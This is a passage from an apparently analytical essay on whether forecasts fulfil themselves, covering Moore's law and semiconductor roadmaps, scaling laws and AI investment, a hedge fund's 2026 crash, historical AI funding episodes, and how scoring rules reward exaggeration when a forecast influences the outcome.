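People close to the industry often say that belief kept Moore's law going. Schaller quotes Moore calling it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" and the computer scientist Carver Mead saying that Moore "gave us permission to believe". Both men were well placed to know how engineers thought, but neither could see what engineers would have done without the law. Schaller interviewed them and still considered this explanation far from proven.

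The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress, arguing that the leading organisations in the industry kept it going because it was a useful way to coordinate. He points out that companies such as Intel did little long-range research themselves and depended on suppliers, universities and consortia, which needed to know what to work on. The roadmaps fit this account well, except for the 1999 edition, which called for a return to three-year generations. Companies ignored it and introduced the next generation after two years. So even if the roadmap worked like legislation, companies followed it only when competition already required the same thing.

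Lécuyer (2020), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, gives Moore and Intel a more deliberate role, arguing that Moore designed the law as a tool for managing research, selling chips and beating competitors. Intel could stay on schedule only if other companies developed the necessary materials and machines, so Moore and his colleagues promoted the law widely and set up the roadmaps. Lécuyer drew on Moore's papers, speeches by Intel's Andrew Grove, and interviews with people from Intel and the Japanese chip industry. Moore later said he didn't think anyone in 1975 was planning their business around his forecast. The two accounts could both be true if Intel's campaign came mostly after 1975. A target can also benefit a whole industry as well as its main promoter.

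The writer Kevin Kelly takes almost the opposite view. According to Mody, Kelly thinks the trend is inherent in the materials of microelectronics, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Some physics supports this. In 1974 the engineer Robert Dennard showed that shrinking a transistor's dimensions and voltage by the same factor makes it faster without raising the power used per unit of area. That explains why making transistors smaller remained worthwhile, but not how fast companies would do it. The change from three-year to two-year generations is hard to explain if the materials set the pace.

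There is also less to explain than the law's reputation suggests, because people kept changing what it meant. It began as a claim about the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest, then became a claim about the most complex chips, then memory chips, and eventually processor speed. A famous graph of Moore's left out chips from 1965 to 1968, since none came near the limit he was trying to show. When Robert Noyce, Intel's other founder, reprinted it for a wider audience in 1977, it looked like an unbroken record. Measurements of 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s show density doubling about every 26 months, and steady growth at that rate accounts for 76% of the variation. That trend is real and impressive, but some of the law's success came from people redefining it to fit what had happened, rather than from the forecast making itself come true.

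### Does progress follow the calendar or the factory?

If Kelly is right, progress should depend mainly on time, but if belief matters because it leads companies to build and sell more, progress should depend on how much they produce. In 1936 the aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles, a rule now called Wright's law. Economists also use a general version of Moore's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year.

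Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested Wright's law, Moore's law and several other rules on 62 technologies, including aluminium, beer and transistors. They fitted each rule to the data available at a past date, then compared its forecasts with later costs. Wright's law did best. Moore's law did almost as well, though somewhat worse over longer periods.

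The two rules are hard to separate because production of most technologies grows at a steady rate. Let *x* be total production to date. Under Wright's law, cost is proportional to *x*⁻ʷ, where *w* measures how quickly producers learn. If *x* grows exponentially at rate *g*, cost is proportional to

(e^(*gt*))⁻ʷ = e^(−*wgt*),

which is Moore's law with cost falling at rate *wg*. Suppose each doubling of total production cuts costs by 20%, and production to date doubles every two years. Costs will then fall by about 11% a year. Someone who sees only the costs could conclude that they depend on the date alone. Nagy and colleagues found that nearly all their technologies had this kind of steady growth, and that the rate they calculated from *w* and *g* closely matched the actual rate of cost reduction.

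To tell the rules apart, researchers need cases where growth in production changes sharply, as it did during the Second World War. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied American military production, which rose quickly and then fell. The armed forces bought weapons because of the war, not because weapons had become cheaper, so the researchers could be more confident that production was affecting cost rather than the reverse. They found that time and production experience contributed roughly equally to the fall in costs.

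If chips are similar, a forecast that persuades companies to produce more will speed up progress, but by less than Wright's law alone would suggest. The comparison is loose, since both studies measured cost, not the number of components on a chip. It is also hard to use the calendar as evidence for Kelly's view. When companies all plan to introduce a new generation every three years, progress will follow the calendar because they planned it that way.

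### How to score a target that moves

The roadmaps were revised about every two years, and it matters which edition a grader uses. Kyu collected the targets that successive editions set for the area of a memory cell, which the table gives in square nanometres. Smaller cells are more advanced. The last figure in each column comes from that column's year, so it is the best guide to what the industry had achieved.

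| Edition | Target for 2013 | Target for 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 4,100 | – |
| 2003 | 6,100 | 2,500 |
| 2005 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2007 | 6,100 | 2,400 |
| 2009 | 3,840 | 1,300 |
| 2011 | 3,140 | 1,300 |
| 2013 | 4,700 | 1,600 |
| 2017 | – | 2,650 |

The 2011 edition's target for 2013 was off by a third, even though it was set only two years ahead, while the 2001 edition's was off by 13%. The 2003 target for 2017 was nearly perfect, but the 2009 target was about half the eventual size. The planners had become more ambitious after a breakthrough in 2007 and later had to retreat. Grading only the final edition would miss these changes. A fairer method is to fix the interval in advance, for example by comparing every edition's five-year targets with the results.

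Accuracy is only part of the grade, though. A revision made while suppliers can still change their plans does little harm and may save a lot of money. One made a month before the deadline leaves them with machines nobody needs yet. Graders should therefore record how much notice a revision gave and whether the companies that relied on the old date moved to the new one together. They should also keep the old targets on record, or the forecast will seem never to have failed, as happened with Moore's law.

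A target can do well on these measures and still be a poor prediction. The 1994 roadmap predicted 130-nanometre chips three years too late, but it gave companies a common list of problems that researchers needed to solve. It would deserve a low rating if toolmakers had trusted its dates and been unprepared when the chips arrived early. But the industry introduced each generation early, which suggests that most toolmakers were ready, and the 1997 edition moved its dates earlier.

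### What a wrong target costs

In the example of the three firms, if all of them could be ready in two years, each earns 3 less with a three-year target than with a two-year one. But if one firm can't be ready in two years, a two-year target leaves each of the others earning 2 instead of 7. The two-year target is worth setting only if the chance that everyone can meet it is above 62.5%. An ambitious target can therefore be worse than a cautious one, even when everyone believes it.

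Shared beliefs about methods can be as expensive as those about dates. In the late 1970s chipmakers expected ordinary optical lithography to stop working by the mid-1980s, and some spent heavily on alternatives, but it was still in use decades later. SEMATECH's planners made a similar mistake in the late 1980s, when they considered X-rays for a generation of chips that turned out not to need them. A common plan makes such mistakes more dangerous because everyone can make the same one. The 64-kilobit chip arrived on time because Japanese companies had chosen a different approach from most American ones.

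A pace that suits the industry may ruin some of its companies. Schaller puts the cost of a new chip factory at $14 million in 1966 and $1.5 billion in 1995. Kyu gives $14 billion for 2015 and notes that many companies could no longer afford to keep up. Some gave up manufacturing and paid specialists such as the Taiwanese company TSMC to make their chips. That was probably good for customers, but it left very few companies making the most advanced chips.

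Customers have reason to worry about slow targets too. Flamm warned that companies that jointly choose a schedule can also jointly decide to slow down, and that governments might eventually have to distinguish useful cooperation from collusion. A slower schedule would save chipmakers money but leave buyers with worse chips. Firms would easily meet such a target and coordinate well around it, so a grader could fault it only for not being worth reaching, and chipmakers and buyers would disagree about that.

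### Do AI trends play the same role?

AI has a coordination problem much like the chip industry's. A developer that wants to train a much larger model in 2029 needs chips, buildings and electricity at the same time. Suppliers have to start work long before then, so they need some idea of how much computing power developers will want. Published trends in training compute, and the scaling laws that give developers a reason to invest, could serve as a common schedule. In that limited sense, a forecast such as "training compute will grow fourfold a year" may work as a target even if nobody meant it as one.

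AI forecasts most closely resemble Moore's law in the 1980s, before the roadmaps, when each company kept pace mainly because it expected its rivals to. AI companies compete on timing in the same way. A trend can still become a shared target under these conditions, as one did among memory-chip makers, who competed fiercely. But companies then follow the trend mainly because they fear falling behind, and that fear may push them to hurry when all of them would be better off going more slowly.

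AI companies publish no joint roadmap of the problems they need to solve and by when, and they keep many of their methods secret. Flamm thinks the chip roadmaps depended on a 1984 US law that partly exempted registered research consortia from competition rules. AI companies might need similar protection to agree on when each new level of capability should arrive, and regulators would have good reason to ask what customers would lose.

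It is also harder to say what an AI target requires. Engineers planning a chip roadmap could start with a feature size and work out the density, voltage and equipment a factory would need. Nobody can yet do this for "AGI by 2030", so a supplier who believes the date still doesn't know how many chips to make. A target for computing power would be much more useful to suppliers, but reaching it wouldn't guarantee any particular capability.

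Moore's law and AI timelines differ most in whether the target is worth reaching. Almost everyone who bought a computer gained from cheaper and faster chips. People disagree about whether reaching AGI sooner would be good, so an AI timeline that coordinated the whole industry might deserve a worse mark than one that everyone ignored.

Some people who fear AGI might hope to use the same mechanism to delay it, by getting companies to agree on a later date. The chip industry's experience is discouraging. In 1999 its planners called for more time between chip generations, and companies didn't slow down, even though the planners had an established roadmap and the support of companies on three continents. A later date for AGI would probably need governments to enforce it, as they do in *AI 2040*.

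## Did AI forecasts cause the investment, and did the investment cause the capabilities?

Historians still disagree about how much belief in Moore's law sped up chipmaking, even though they have decades of industry roadmaps to study. AI timelines have a shorter record. An AI timeline can fulfil itself through investment only if two steps succeed, and both have failed before. The forecast has to raise spending above what companies would have spent anyway, and the extra money has to produce capabilities that would otherwise have come later.

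### Scaling laws as a reason to invest

The most useful forecast that an AI company could show a funder in 2020 had no date in it. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models of many sizes and measured their loss, which is lower when a model is better at predicting the next piece of text. They found that if developers divide their computing power sensibly between a bigger model and more training, the loss falls along a smooth curve:

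loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05),

where *C* is the computing power used for training. Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times as much (2²⁰). Some of the trends in the paper held over more than seven factors of ten.

This is a conditional forecast. It predicts the loss that a given amount of computing power will produce, but not whether anyone will pay for that computing power. Publishing the forecast doesn't change the loss at a given amount of computing power, but it does give funders a reason to pay for more.

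The predicted drop in loss wasn't a very attractive reason to invest on its own. Halving the loss would take a million times the computing power, and funders also had to believe that lower loss would bring abilities that customers wanted. OpenAI's GPT-3 model made this easier to believe a few months later. Its loss stayed close to the predicted curve with about a hundred times more computing power than earlier models had used, and it could attempt tasks such as translation after seeing a few examples.

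The law also contained an expensive mistake. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times the computing power to make their models 5.5 times as big but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found in 2022 that model size and text should grow in equal proportion. Their model outperformed one four times its size trained with the same computing power, so developers who followed the original advice had been getting less for their money.

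Four of the ten people who wrote the 2020 paper went on to co-found Anthropic, which used forecasts to raise money. *Anthropic's $5B, 4-year plan to take on OpenAI* (TechCrunch, 2023) describes the company's fundraising documents. Anthropic wanted to spend $1 billion over 18 months on a model ten times more capable than the best model at the time. It told investors that the companies with the best models in 2025 or 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", which gave those who believed it a reason to invest soon if they were going to invest at all.

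Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, complained that the leading AI companies publish many studies that help their fundraising. The scaling laws did help OpenAI raise money, but a rival company with no interest in helping it do so checked them, corrected one part, and confirmed that more computing power kept lowering the loss.

### Founders and donors

Forecasts also drew people into AI before there was much money in it. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023 that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil had convinced him, more than 20 years earlier, that computing power would keep growing exponentially. Legg concluded that human-level AI had a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Eliezer Yudkowsky, best known for warning that AI could kill everyone, had helped DeepMind get funded and had been critical to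 the decision to start OpenAI.

These are recollections, and people tend to remember their careers as having a clear beginning. An email from May 2015 is better evidence because Altman wrote it before OpenAI existed. He told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. Musk later became one of OpenAI's main donors.

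It's hard to know how much difference such forecasts made. Nobody records how many people read Kurzweil and didn't go into AI, and Legg might have gone into AI without reading Kurzweil's book. But when only a handful of people were trying to build AGI, a forecast that recruited two or three of them could have mattered a great deal. The same forecast would matter much less today, when AI companies employ thousands of researchers and have many reasons to hire more.

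### From an essay to a hedge fund

Aschenbrenner's hedge fund is an unusually direct example of a forecast attracting investment. He published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, and by July he had raised $225 million for a fund of the same name, according to *How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026). The money came from Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe, and the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross.

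At least two investors in Aschenbrenner's hedge fund invested because of his forecast. Goldman (2025), in *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy…*, interviewed one of them, the manager of another hedge fund. Aschenbrenner had told him that AGI would affect the world economy so much that only the biggest and most liquid markets could take full advantage of it. The other investor, Graham Duncan, compared Aschenbrenner to the few people who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages.

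The fund's disclosed US holdings rose from $255 million at the end of 2024 to $5.5 billion a year later, according to *Situational Awareness LP* (2026), a history based on regulatory filings. ForkLog points out that such holdings aren't profit, since they also grow when a fund takes in new money or borrows. But the fund also gained 47% in the first half of 2025, when the S&P 500 gained about 6%, and 439% in the first half of 2026.

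Most of that money never reached an AI company. When a fund buys existing shares in a memory-chip maker, it pays the previous owner. The chipmaker benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it easier to raise money for a new factory. The fund's stake in Anthropic may have financed AI research more directly. A former strategist in the effective altruism movement told Goldman that a fund of this size was "meaningfully providing capital".

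By March 2026 the fund had raised about $1.8 billion from 95 investors. That is less than 0.2% of TrendForce's $957 billion estimate of cloud companies' capital spending in 2026. The essay may have persuaded many other people to invest, but nobody has measured how many.

### The crash of July 2026

*The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the fund had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own to make its bets. In July investors began to worry that companies were spending too much on AI without clear returns, and memory-chip shares fell by about 30%. The fund had also bet against software companies, whose shares rose. AsiaOne's *Gen Z AI star Leopold Aschenbrenner's $57b hedge fund faces meltdown* (2026) reports that on July 24 Aschenbrenner told his investors it was a particularly good time to add money.

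Within days Aschenbrenner's banks were demanding more collateral. He sold shares to meet the demands, which pushed prices down and led to further demands. Other traders had worked out what he owned and bet against it, expecting him to have to sell. He compared this to a bank run, and it resembles Merton's parable. His investors couldn't easily withdraw because they had agreed to leave their money in for two years, but his lenders had made no such promise. On July 30 the investment firm Citadel bought most of his publicly traded shares at more than 10% below their market value.

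The shares he sold jumped by 15% to 29% about a day later, according to 虎嗅网's *周末两条刷屏内容都关于Anthropic，人类工作终结* (2026). Risk.net's *Hedge fund of the year* (2026) reports that Citadel later sold the positions at a profit.

Published figures for the fund's size before the crash differ. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness soars past $20bn* covered its growth in June. On July 30, Faber (2026), in *Star AI investor Leopold Aschenbrenner is unwinding trades after steep losses*, called it a $24 billion fund. A day later Son, writing for the same broadcaster, reported that its assets had peaked at $45 billion, and Roytburg called the same $45 billion "capital". Both reported that about $10 billion was left.

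These numbers can't all describe investors' own money, because the fund's 67% loss in July would have reduced $45 billion to about $15 billion, not $10 billion. Perhaps the $45 billion included some assets bought with loans, or the $10 billion left something out. We can only be confident that the fund controlled tens of billions of dollars and lost about two-thirds of its investors' money in a month.

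The percentages are more reliable because they are consistent with each other. An investor who put in $100 at the start of 2026 had $539 by the end of June. *After a 65% loss, Aschenbrenner bets on Anthropic and against Nvidia* (Dina, 2026) reports a 65% loss for the third quarter, which would leave $189. That is consistent with the 88.5% gain it reports for the year to September. But an investor who put in $100 at the end of June had $35 left by the end of September.

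In the same letter to investors, dated November 24, Aschenbrenner forecasts "full-on superintelligence" in 2028. 凤凰网's *AI股神”167页投资信引爆硅谷，马斯克亲自下场点评* (2026) reports that he expects Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to automate half of the company's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November 2027. He admits that the curve behind these two figures is a hypothesis that he did not fit to data. He also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to be earning more than $1 trillion a year between them by the end of 2027.

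### Why trading profit is a poor score

The fund's returns are a poor way to judge the essay. By that measure, Aschenbrenner's forecast would have looked excellent in June, terrible in July, and fairly good again by September, although it had barely changed.

One problem is that a trade can make money even when the forecast behind it is less accurate than the market price. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a certain capability arrives by 2028 costs 10 cents, which implies a probability of 10%. A forecaster believes the probability is 60%, and the true probability is 30%. The forecaster buys the contract and on average triples their money, because it is worth 30 cents. Buying is profitable on average whenever the true probability is above the price, however much the forecaster overestimates it. But the forecast was further from the truth than the price was. Its error adds (0.6 − 0.3)² = 0.09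 to the forecaster's expected Brier score, while the market's error adds only (0.1 − 0.3)² = 0.04 to the market's.

Aschenbrenner's trades also tested only part of his predictions. Shares in memory-chip makers and power companies go up when companies build more data centres, whether or not those data centres ever produce AGI. His profits up to June are good evidence that he understood the demand for hardware earlier than most investors did, but much weaker evidence about superintelligence in 2028.

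Borrowing makes profit an even worse guide to whether a forecast was right. Suppose two investors each have $100 and correctly predict that a share will rise from $100 to $140, but it dips to $70 first. One buys a single share with their own money and ends up with $140. The other borrows $300 and buys four shares. When the price falls to $75, the shares are worth exactly what the investor owes, so the bank sells them, and the investor has nothing left when the price recovers. Aschenbrenner's fund survived partly because about a third of its holdings were in private companies, which it managed to keep.

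The Kelly criterion gives the stake that makes a gambler's bankroll grow fastest in the long run. For an even-money bet with a 60% chance of winning, that stake is 20% of the bankroll, and after 100 such bets a typical gambler would have about 7.5 times their starting money. Someone who staked half of their bankroll each time would typically end up with about 3% of it, despite having the same correct belief about the odds. When The Free Press' *How to Lose $35 Billion* asked the hedge fund manager Cliff Asness about the crash, he replied, "You never go full Kelly". Investors usually bet less than the Kelly stake because their estimates of the odds may be wrong.

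Followers also make a forecaster's profits a less reliable measure of his forecasts. If enough people copy his trades, prices rise after each disclosure, and he profits without having learned anything new about AI. Investors studied the fund's quarterly filings to decide what to buy. When AI shares fell after DeepSeek released its reasoning model in January 2025, one large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." In July this attention hurt him, because traders who knew his positions could profit from his difficulties.

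Citadel's profit is perhaps the best argument against scoring forecasts by investment returns. Citadel acquired many of the same shares as Aschenbrenner, a few days later and at a lower price, and could make money on them without believing anything about AGI. The grade for the November letter should therefore depend on how much of Anthropic's research Claude is doing in June 2027, not on the fund's returns.

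### Other explanations for the spending

Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount* (2025) called belief in AGI and its timing one of the most powerful forces in the AI economy. An alternative explanation is that companies invest in AI because customers pay for it. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $1 billion at the start of 2025 to $81 billion in October 2026, according to 凤凰网. A company whose sales grow that fast would buy more computers even if its managers did not believe in AGI.

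Revenue can't explain the earliest investments, though. Microsoft put $1 billion into OpenAI in July 2019, when OpenAI had almost nothing to sell. This was more than three years before ChatGPT and six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. One of Microsoft's reasons appears in an internal email from the month before, which came out in an antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote that he had become very worried about how far the company was behind Google in training large models. He was worried about Google's existing abilities more than about when AGI would arrive.

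Revenue doesn't fully explain the latest commitments either. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic has promised about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 11 years of revenue at October's rate. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, so it can meet these commitments only if revenue keeps growing or investors keep funding it. Somebody at Anthropic must have forecast one or the other, but it could have been an ordinary sales forecast. Revenue could triple without AGI, and if it then stayed flat, the commitments would equal less than four years of revenue.

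Some investors reason from AI timelines. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in a podcast interview in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that he saw more risk in building too slowly. He argued that if superintelligence was possible in three years and Meta had planned for five, Meta would be badly placed for the most important technology of all. By this reasoning, even a modest chance of a short timeline justifies heavy spending.

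A third possibility is that forecasts and spending have a common cause. AI researchers see that models keep improving as they get bigger. Some of them write essays about it, and others ask their employers for more chips. The spending would have happened without the essays, though they seem to have caused it because they appear first. In that case, the response function would be nearly flat.

*Situational Awareness* fits this explanation rather well. An expert on AI governance told Goldman that Aschenbrenner had taken common wisdom inside the leading AI companies and packaged it attractively. The companies already knew what their staff believed, but outsiders such as the Collisons and Washington officials may have needed an essay to learn it. Published timelines therefore probably had more effect on people outside the companies than on the companies' own plans.

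The leading companies would probably still have spent most of what they did if nobody had published any AI timelines. But they would probably have spent much less, especially before 2023, if nobody at those companies had privately believed that AGI was possible soon. Only the public forecasts are performative, although some of the private beliefs began with public forecasts, as Legg's did.

### Evidence that could settle it

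Timing is the easiest evidence to get. If forecasts drive investment, spending should rise after an influential forecast even when no new model or sales figure has come out. An essay that repackages old ideas makes a good test because it spreads a forecast to more people without adding evidence for it. A researcher could compare funds whose managers read *Situational Awareness* in the summer of 2024 with similar funds whose managers didn't, though any difference might arise because the readers were already more interested in AI.

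The crash provided a rough test in the other direction. Investors lost confidence in July, chip shares had their worst month since 2002, and the best-known AI forecaster in finance nearly went out of business. Yet Fortune reports that Anthropic's revenue was about 47% higher in the third quarter than in the second. Growth had slowed, but it's hard to believe that customers were buying because of a hedge fund manager's forecast. Companies order data centres far ahead, so if the loss of confidence affected that spending, most of the effect would not show until 2027.

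Internal documents would be better evidence still. Executives asking a board for $10 billion have to explain what the money is for, and their paper might show whether the directors expected AGI by a certain date, a certain number of customers, or a rival's new model. Lawsuits have already made a few internal documents public, including emails from Altman and Scott. One could also check whether a company's spreadsheet includes a date for AGI. If changing that date from 2028 to 2040 would have led the company to cancel a data centre, the timeline affected the decision to invest.

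Investors' public statements are the weakest of the three, since investors in AI companies gain if others share their optimism. Statements made to a sceptical audience, or against the speaker's interests, deserve more weight. NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that the bank Barclays turned away Aschenbrenner's fund because the fund was too exposed to one sector. Barclays gave up fees by refusing, so its concern was probably sincere.

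On the evidence so far, forecasts mattered most when AI companies had no revenue, and they matter less now that revenue from customers covers much of the cost. They still affect how far ahead companies are willing to commit.

### How much sooner does the money bring a capability?

Suppose AGI needs 100,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold each year. Spending and better algorithms contribute equally to that growth, each multiplying effective compute by about 3.2 a year. AGI is then five years away.

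If growth from spending halves to 0.25 factors of ten a year, the total falls to 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 factors of ten a year, and AGI takes 5 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 6.7 years. The table adds three more cases.

| What happens | Factors of ten a year | Years to AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Spending and algorithms continue as before | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | 5 |
| Growth from spending falls by a fifth | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | 5.6 |
| Growth from spending halves | 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75 | 6.7 |
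| Growth from spending stops | 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 | 10 |
| Growth from spending halves and algorithms slow down equally | 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 | 10 |

The last case matters because researchers need computing power to test new algorithms, as Whitfill and colleagues assume in their model. Less spending would then slow both the growth of computing power and progress in algorithms, and the delay would be five years instead of 1.7.

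The second case assumes that forecasts caused a fifth of the growth in spending. Without them, AGI would have taken about seven months longer. A difference that small could hardly explain why a forecast was accurate to within a year or two.

A one-off increase in spending has even less effect. If a famous essay permanently doubled AI spending but left the growth rate of spending unchanged, effective compute would double, a gain of about 0.3 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that would bring AGI forward by less than four months. A forecast can move the date by years only if it makes spending grow faster year after year.

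These numbers are illustrative. The starting figures follow Aschenbrenner's estimate of past growth, but some of the growth in hardware comes from better chips, which cost no extra money. His November letter also argues that AI is now speeding up algorithmic progress. If algorithms contributed a factor of ten a year, AGI would be 3.3 years away, and halving the growth from spending would delay it by only eight months. But AI that does research needs a lot of computing power to run, so money might matter more than it does in that calculation.

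The example also assumes that AGI arrives at a known level of effective compute. Nobody knows that level, or whether more computing power and the current kind of algorithmic progress are enough to produce AGI.

### The Fifth Generation

In the 1980s a forecast attracted a great deal of money, but the predicted capabilities didn't follow. Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry started a ten-year project in 1982 to build a "fifth generation" of computers. Its planners expected computers in the 1990s to hold conversations, translate languages and draw conclusions from large stores of knowledge. They planned to achieve this by building computers that could make many logical inferences at once.

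Americans took the Japanese forecast seriously. In *The Fifth Generation* (1983), the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that Japan could take over the computer industry. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, then spent about $1 billion over ten years on its Strategic Computing programme, whose goals included a driverless military vehicle and an AI assistant for fighter pilots. Britain started the £350 million Alvey programme. The forecast wasn't the only reason for this spending, since DARPA had military uses for the machines, but it was a large part of the public argument.

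In 1992 the *New York Times* reported that the Japanese project was ending after spending more than $400 million without reaching many of its goals. The project had built working parallel computers, but few companies wanted them because ordinary computers had improved so fast. The ministry offered to give the software away. DARPA's programme produced useful computing research, but not the machine intelligence it had set out to build. Computers that could hold a general conversation arrived about 30 years later and used neural networks, which had little to do with the Japanese design.

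So the forecast brought in the investment, but the investment didn't produce the capabilities. The planners of the Fifth Generation had no measurements they could use to predict how much better a machine would get at conversation if they doubled the spending. Programmers had to write much of the machines' knowledge by hand, and each new subject needed new rules. In 2020 a funder could look at the loss of a series of small models before paying for a large one, and could stop if the curve flattened. This is the best reason to think that today's spending won't end as the Fifth Generation did. It isn't a guarantee, because the curve only predicts loss, and whether lower loss will lead to AGI is still a matter of judgement.

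The episode also shows how a grader who looked only at money could go wrong. In 1985 the forecast would have seemed to be coming true, because governments on three continents were funding work toward it.

### The Lighthill report

Pessimistic forecasts can cut off funding too. In 1972 Britain's Science Research Council asked the mathematician James Lighthill to review AI research. His report, published the next year, found that no part of AI had produced the major impact its researchers had promised. One of his main reasons was the "combinatorial explosion". A program that works by trying possibilities may solve a toy problem but fail on a real one, because the number of possibilities grows so fast with the size of the problem. He expected useful automation and the study of the brain to each make progress over the next 25 years, but he expected the attempt to join them in general-purpose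 robots to fade away.

The council then cut its support, and AI research shrank at most British universities. British AI made little progress for the rest of the decade, as anyone who believed the report would have predicted. There are two reasons to doubt that the forecast was self-fulfilling, even though it looks that way.

The council may already have wanted to cut funding. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020) found that the council had steered the supposedly independent report from the start. If so, the council's scepticism was a common cause of the report and the cuts, and a more sympathetic reviewer might not have prevented them.

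More money might also have achieved little. Computers of the 1970s were millions of times weaker than those that later made neural networks work, and British grants could not have changed that. American researchers had more funding for much of the period and ran into the same combinatorial explosion. Lighthill was largely right about the methods of the time, whatever effect his report had on the researchers using them.

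The cuts may still have led some of the researchers who mattered later to leave Britain. Geoffrey Hinton was studying neural networks at Edinburgh when the report came out. Afterwards he had trouble finding funding in Britain and moved to the United States, where he continued the work, which became part of the basis for today's AI. The report therefore probably did more to move AI research out of Britain than to delay AI.

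## Can a scoring rule reward honesty when the forecast changes the outcome?

Under the Brier score, rain forecasters do best on average by reporting the probabilities they believe, but only because their forecasts don't affect the weather. Influential forecasters who gain money or prestige from accuracy have a reason to want whichever outcome is easier to predict. Lighthill wasn't paid for accuracy, but if the research council had paid him that way, he would have had a reason to want the cuts, because progress is easy to predict in a field with no money.

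### How exaggeration can improve a score

Suppose a tournament asks a well-known forecaster for the probability of AGI by 2035 and publishes the answer. Investors read it, and their reaction changes the true probability along a straight line:

*f*(*p*) = *c* + *a*(*p* − *c*).

Here *c* is the fixed point and *a* is the forecaster's influence. If *a* is 0.3, publishing a figure 10 points higher raises the true chance of AGI by 3 points. An honest forecaster publishes *c*.

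The expected Brier score (lower is better) is again the sum of two parts, inaccuracy and unpredictability:

(*p* − *f*)² + *f*(1 − *f*).

An influential forecaster can reduce the second part as well as the first, by pushing the true probability towards 0 or 1.

Let *d* = *p* − *c* be the amount of exaggeration. The expected score then becomes

*c*(1 − *c*) − *a*(2*c* − 1)*d* + (1 − 2*a*)*d*².

An honest forecaster, with *d* = 0, scores *c*(1 − *c*). If *c* is above 50%, a little upward exaggeration lowers the score, because the middle term is proportional to *d* while the last term grows only with its square. When *a* is below 0.5, the lowest score comes from publishing

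*p* = *c* + *a*(2*c* − 1) / (2(1 − 2*a*)),

provided that this is between 0 and 1. With *c* = 0.7 and *a* = 0.3, the best report is 0.7 + 0.12/0.8 = 0.85.

| Published | True probability becomes | Inaccuracy | Unpredictability | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.210 |
| 80% | 73% | 0.005 | 0.197 | 0.202 |
| 85% | 74.5% | 0.011 | 0.190 | 0.201 |
| 90% | 76% | 0.020 | 0.182 | 0.202 |
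| 100% | 79% | 0.044 | 0.166 | 0.210 |

Publishing 85% improves the forecaster's expected score from 0.210 to 0.201 (lower is better), but it misleads readers because it is 10.5 percentage points too high. Even a forecaster who declares AGI certain gets the same expected score as an honest one.

Small exaggerations are especially tempting. Publishing 71% instead of 70% adds only about 0.00005 to the inaccuracy but reduces the unpredictability by 0.0012, roughly 25 times as much.

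For unlikely events, the incentive is instead to report too low a figure. If the correct forecast is 20% and *a* is still 0.3, the best report is 0%, which lowers the true chance to 14%. The forecaster has a reason to misreport unless the correct forecast is exactly 50%.

When people heed a warning, *a* is negative. If the correct forecast of a disaster is 70% and *a* is −0.3, the report that scores best is about 66%. The forecaster understates the danger slightly, so fewer people act and the disaster becomes a little more predictable.

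In the bank-run example, the fixed point with the best Brier score is an extreme one. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for a yes-or-no question, under any strictly proper rule, the best-scoring fixed point is always the highest or the lowest. A newspaper editor who cared only about the Brier score, where lower is better, would do better by incorrectly publishing a 100% chance of a run, for an expected score of 0.054, than by correctly publishing 90%, for an expected score of 0.09.

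### How far a better rule can help

The same problem arises with other scoring rules and with nonlinear reactions. Oesterheld and colleagues consider any smooth, strictly proper rule and suppose that the response function is drawn at random from a wide range of smooth curves. Leaving aside reports of complete certainty, the probability that the best-scoring report is also a fixed point is then zero. It can happen only by coincidence, for example if the forecast has no effect at exactly the point where it is correct.

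The size of the error matters more than its existence. For the Brier score and a yes-or-no question, they show that the gap between the best report and the resulting true probability is at most

influence × the report's distance from 50%.

In the example this is 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105, the gap in the table. For most AI forecasters, *a* is probably much smaller than 0.3, since AI companies would have spent most of their money even if nobody had published timelines. If *a* is 0.02, the gap can't exceed one percentage point. A forecaster whose correct figure is 70% would then score best by exaggerating by 0.4 points, which is many times smaller than ordinary errors of judgement about AI.

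The choice of rule can reduce the error when influence is large. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so anyone who declares an event certain and is wrong receives an infinitely bad score. Its worst possible gap is about 0.22 times the forecaster's influence, compared with 0.5 times for the Brier score. In the example, the best report is just under 80% with the logarithmic score, down from 85% with the Brier score.

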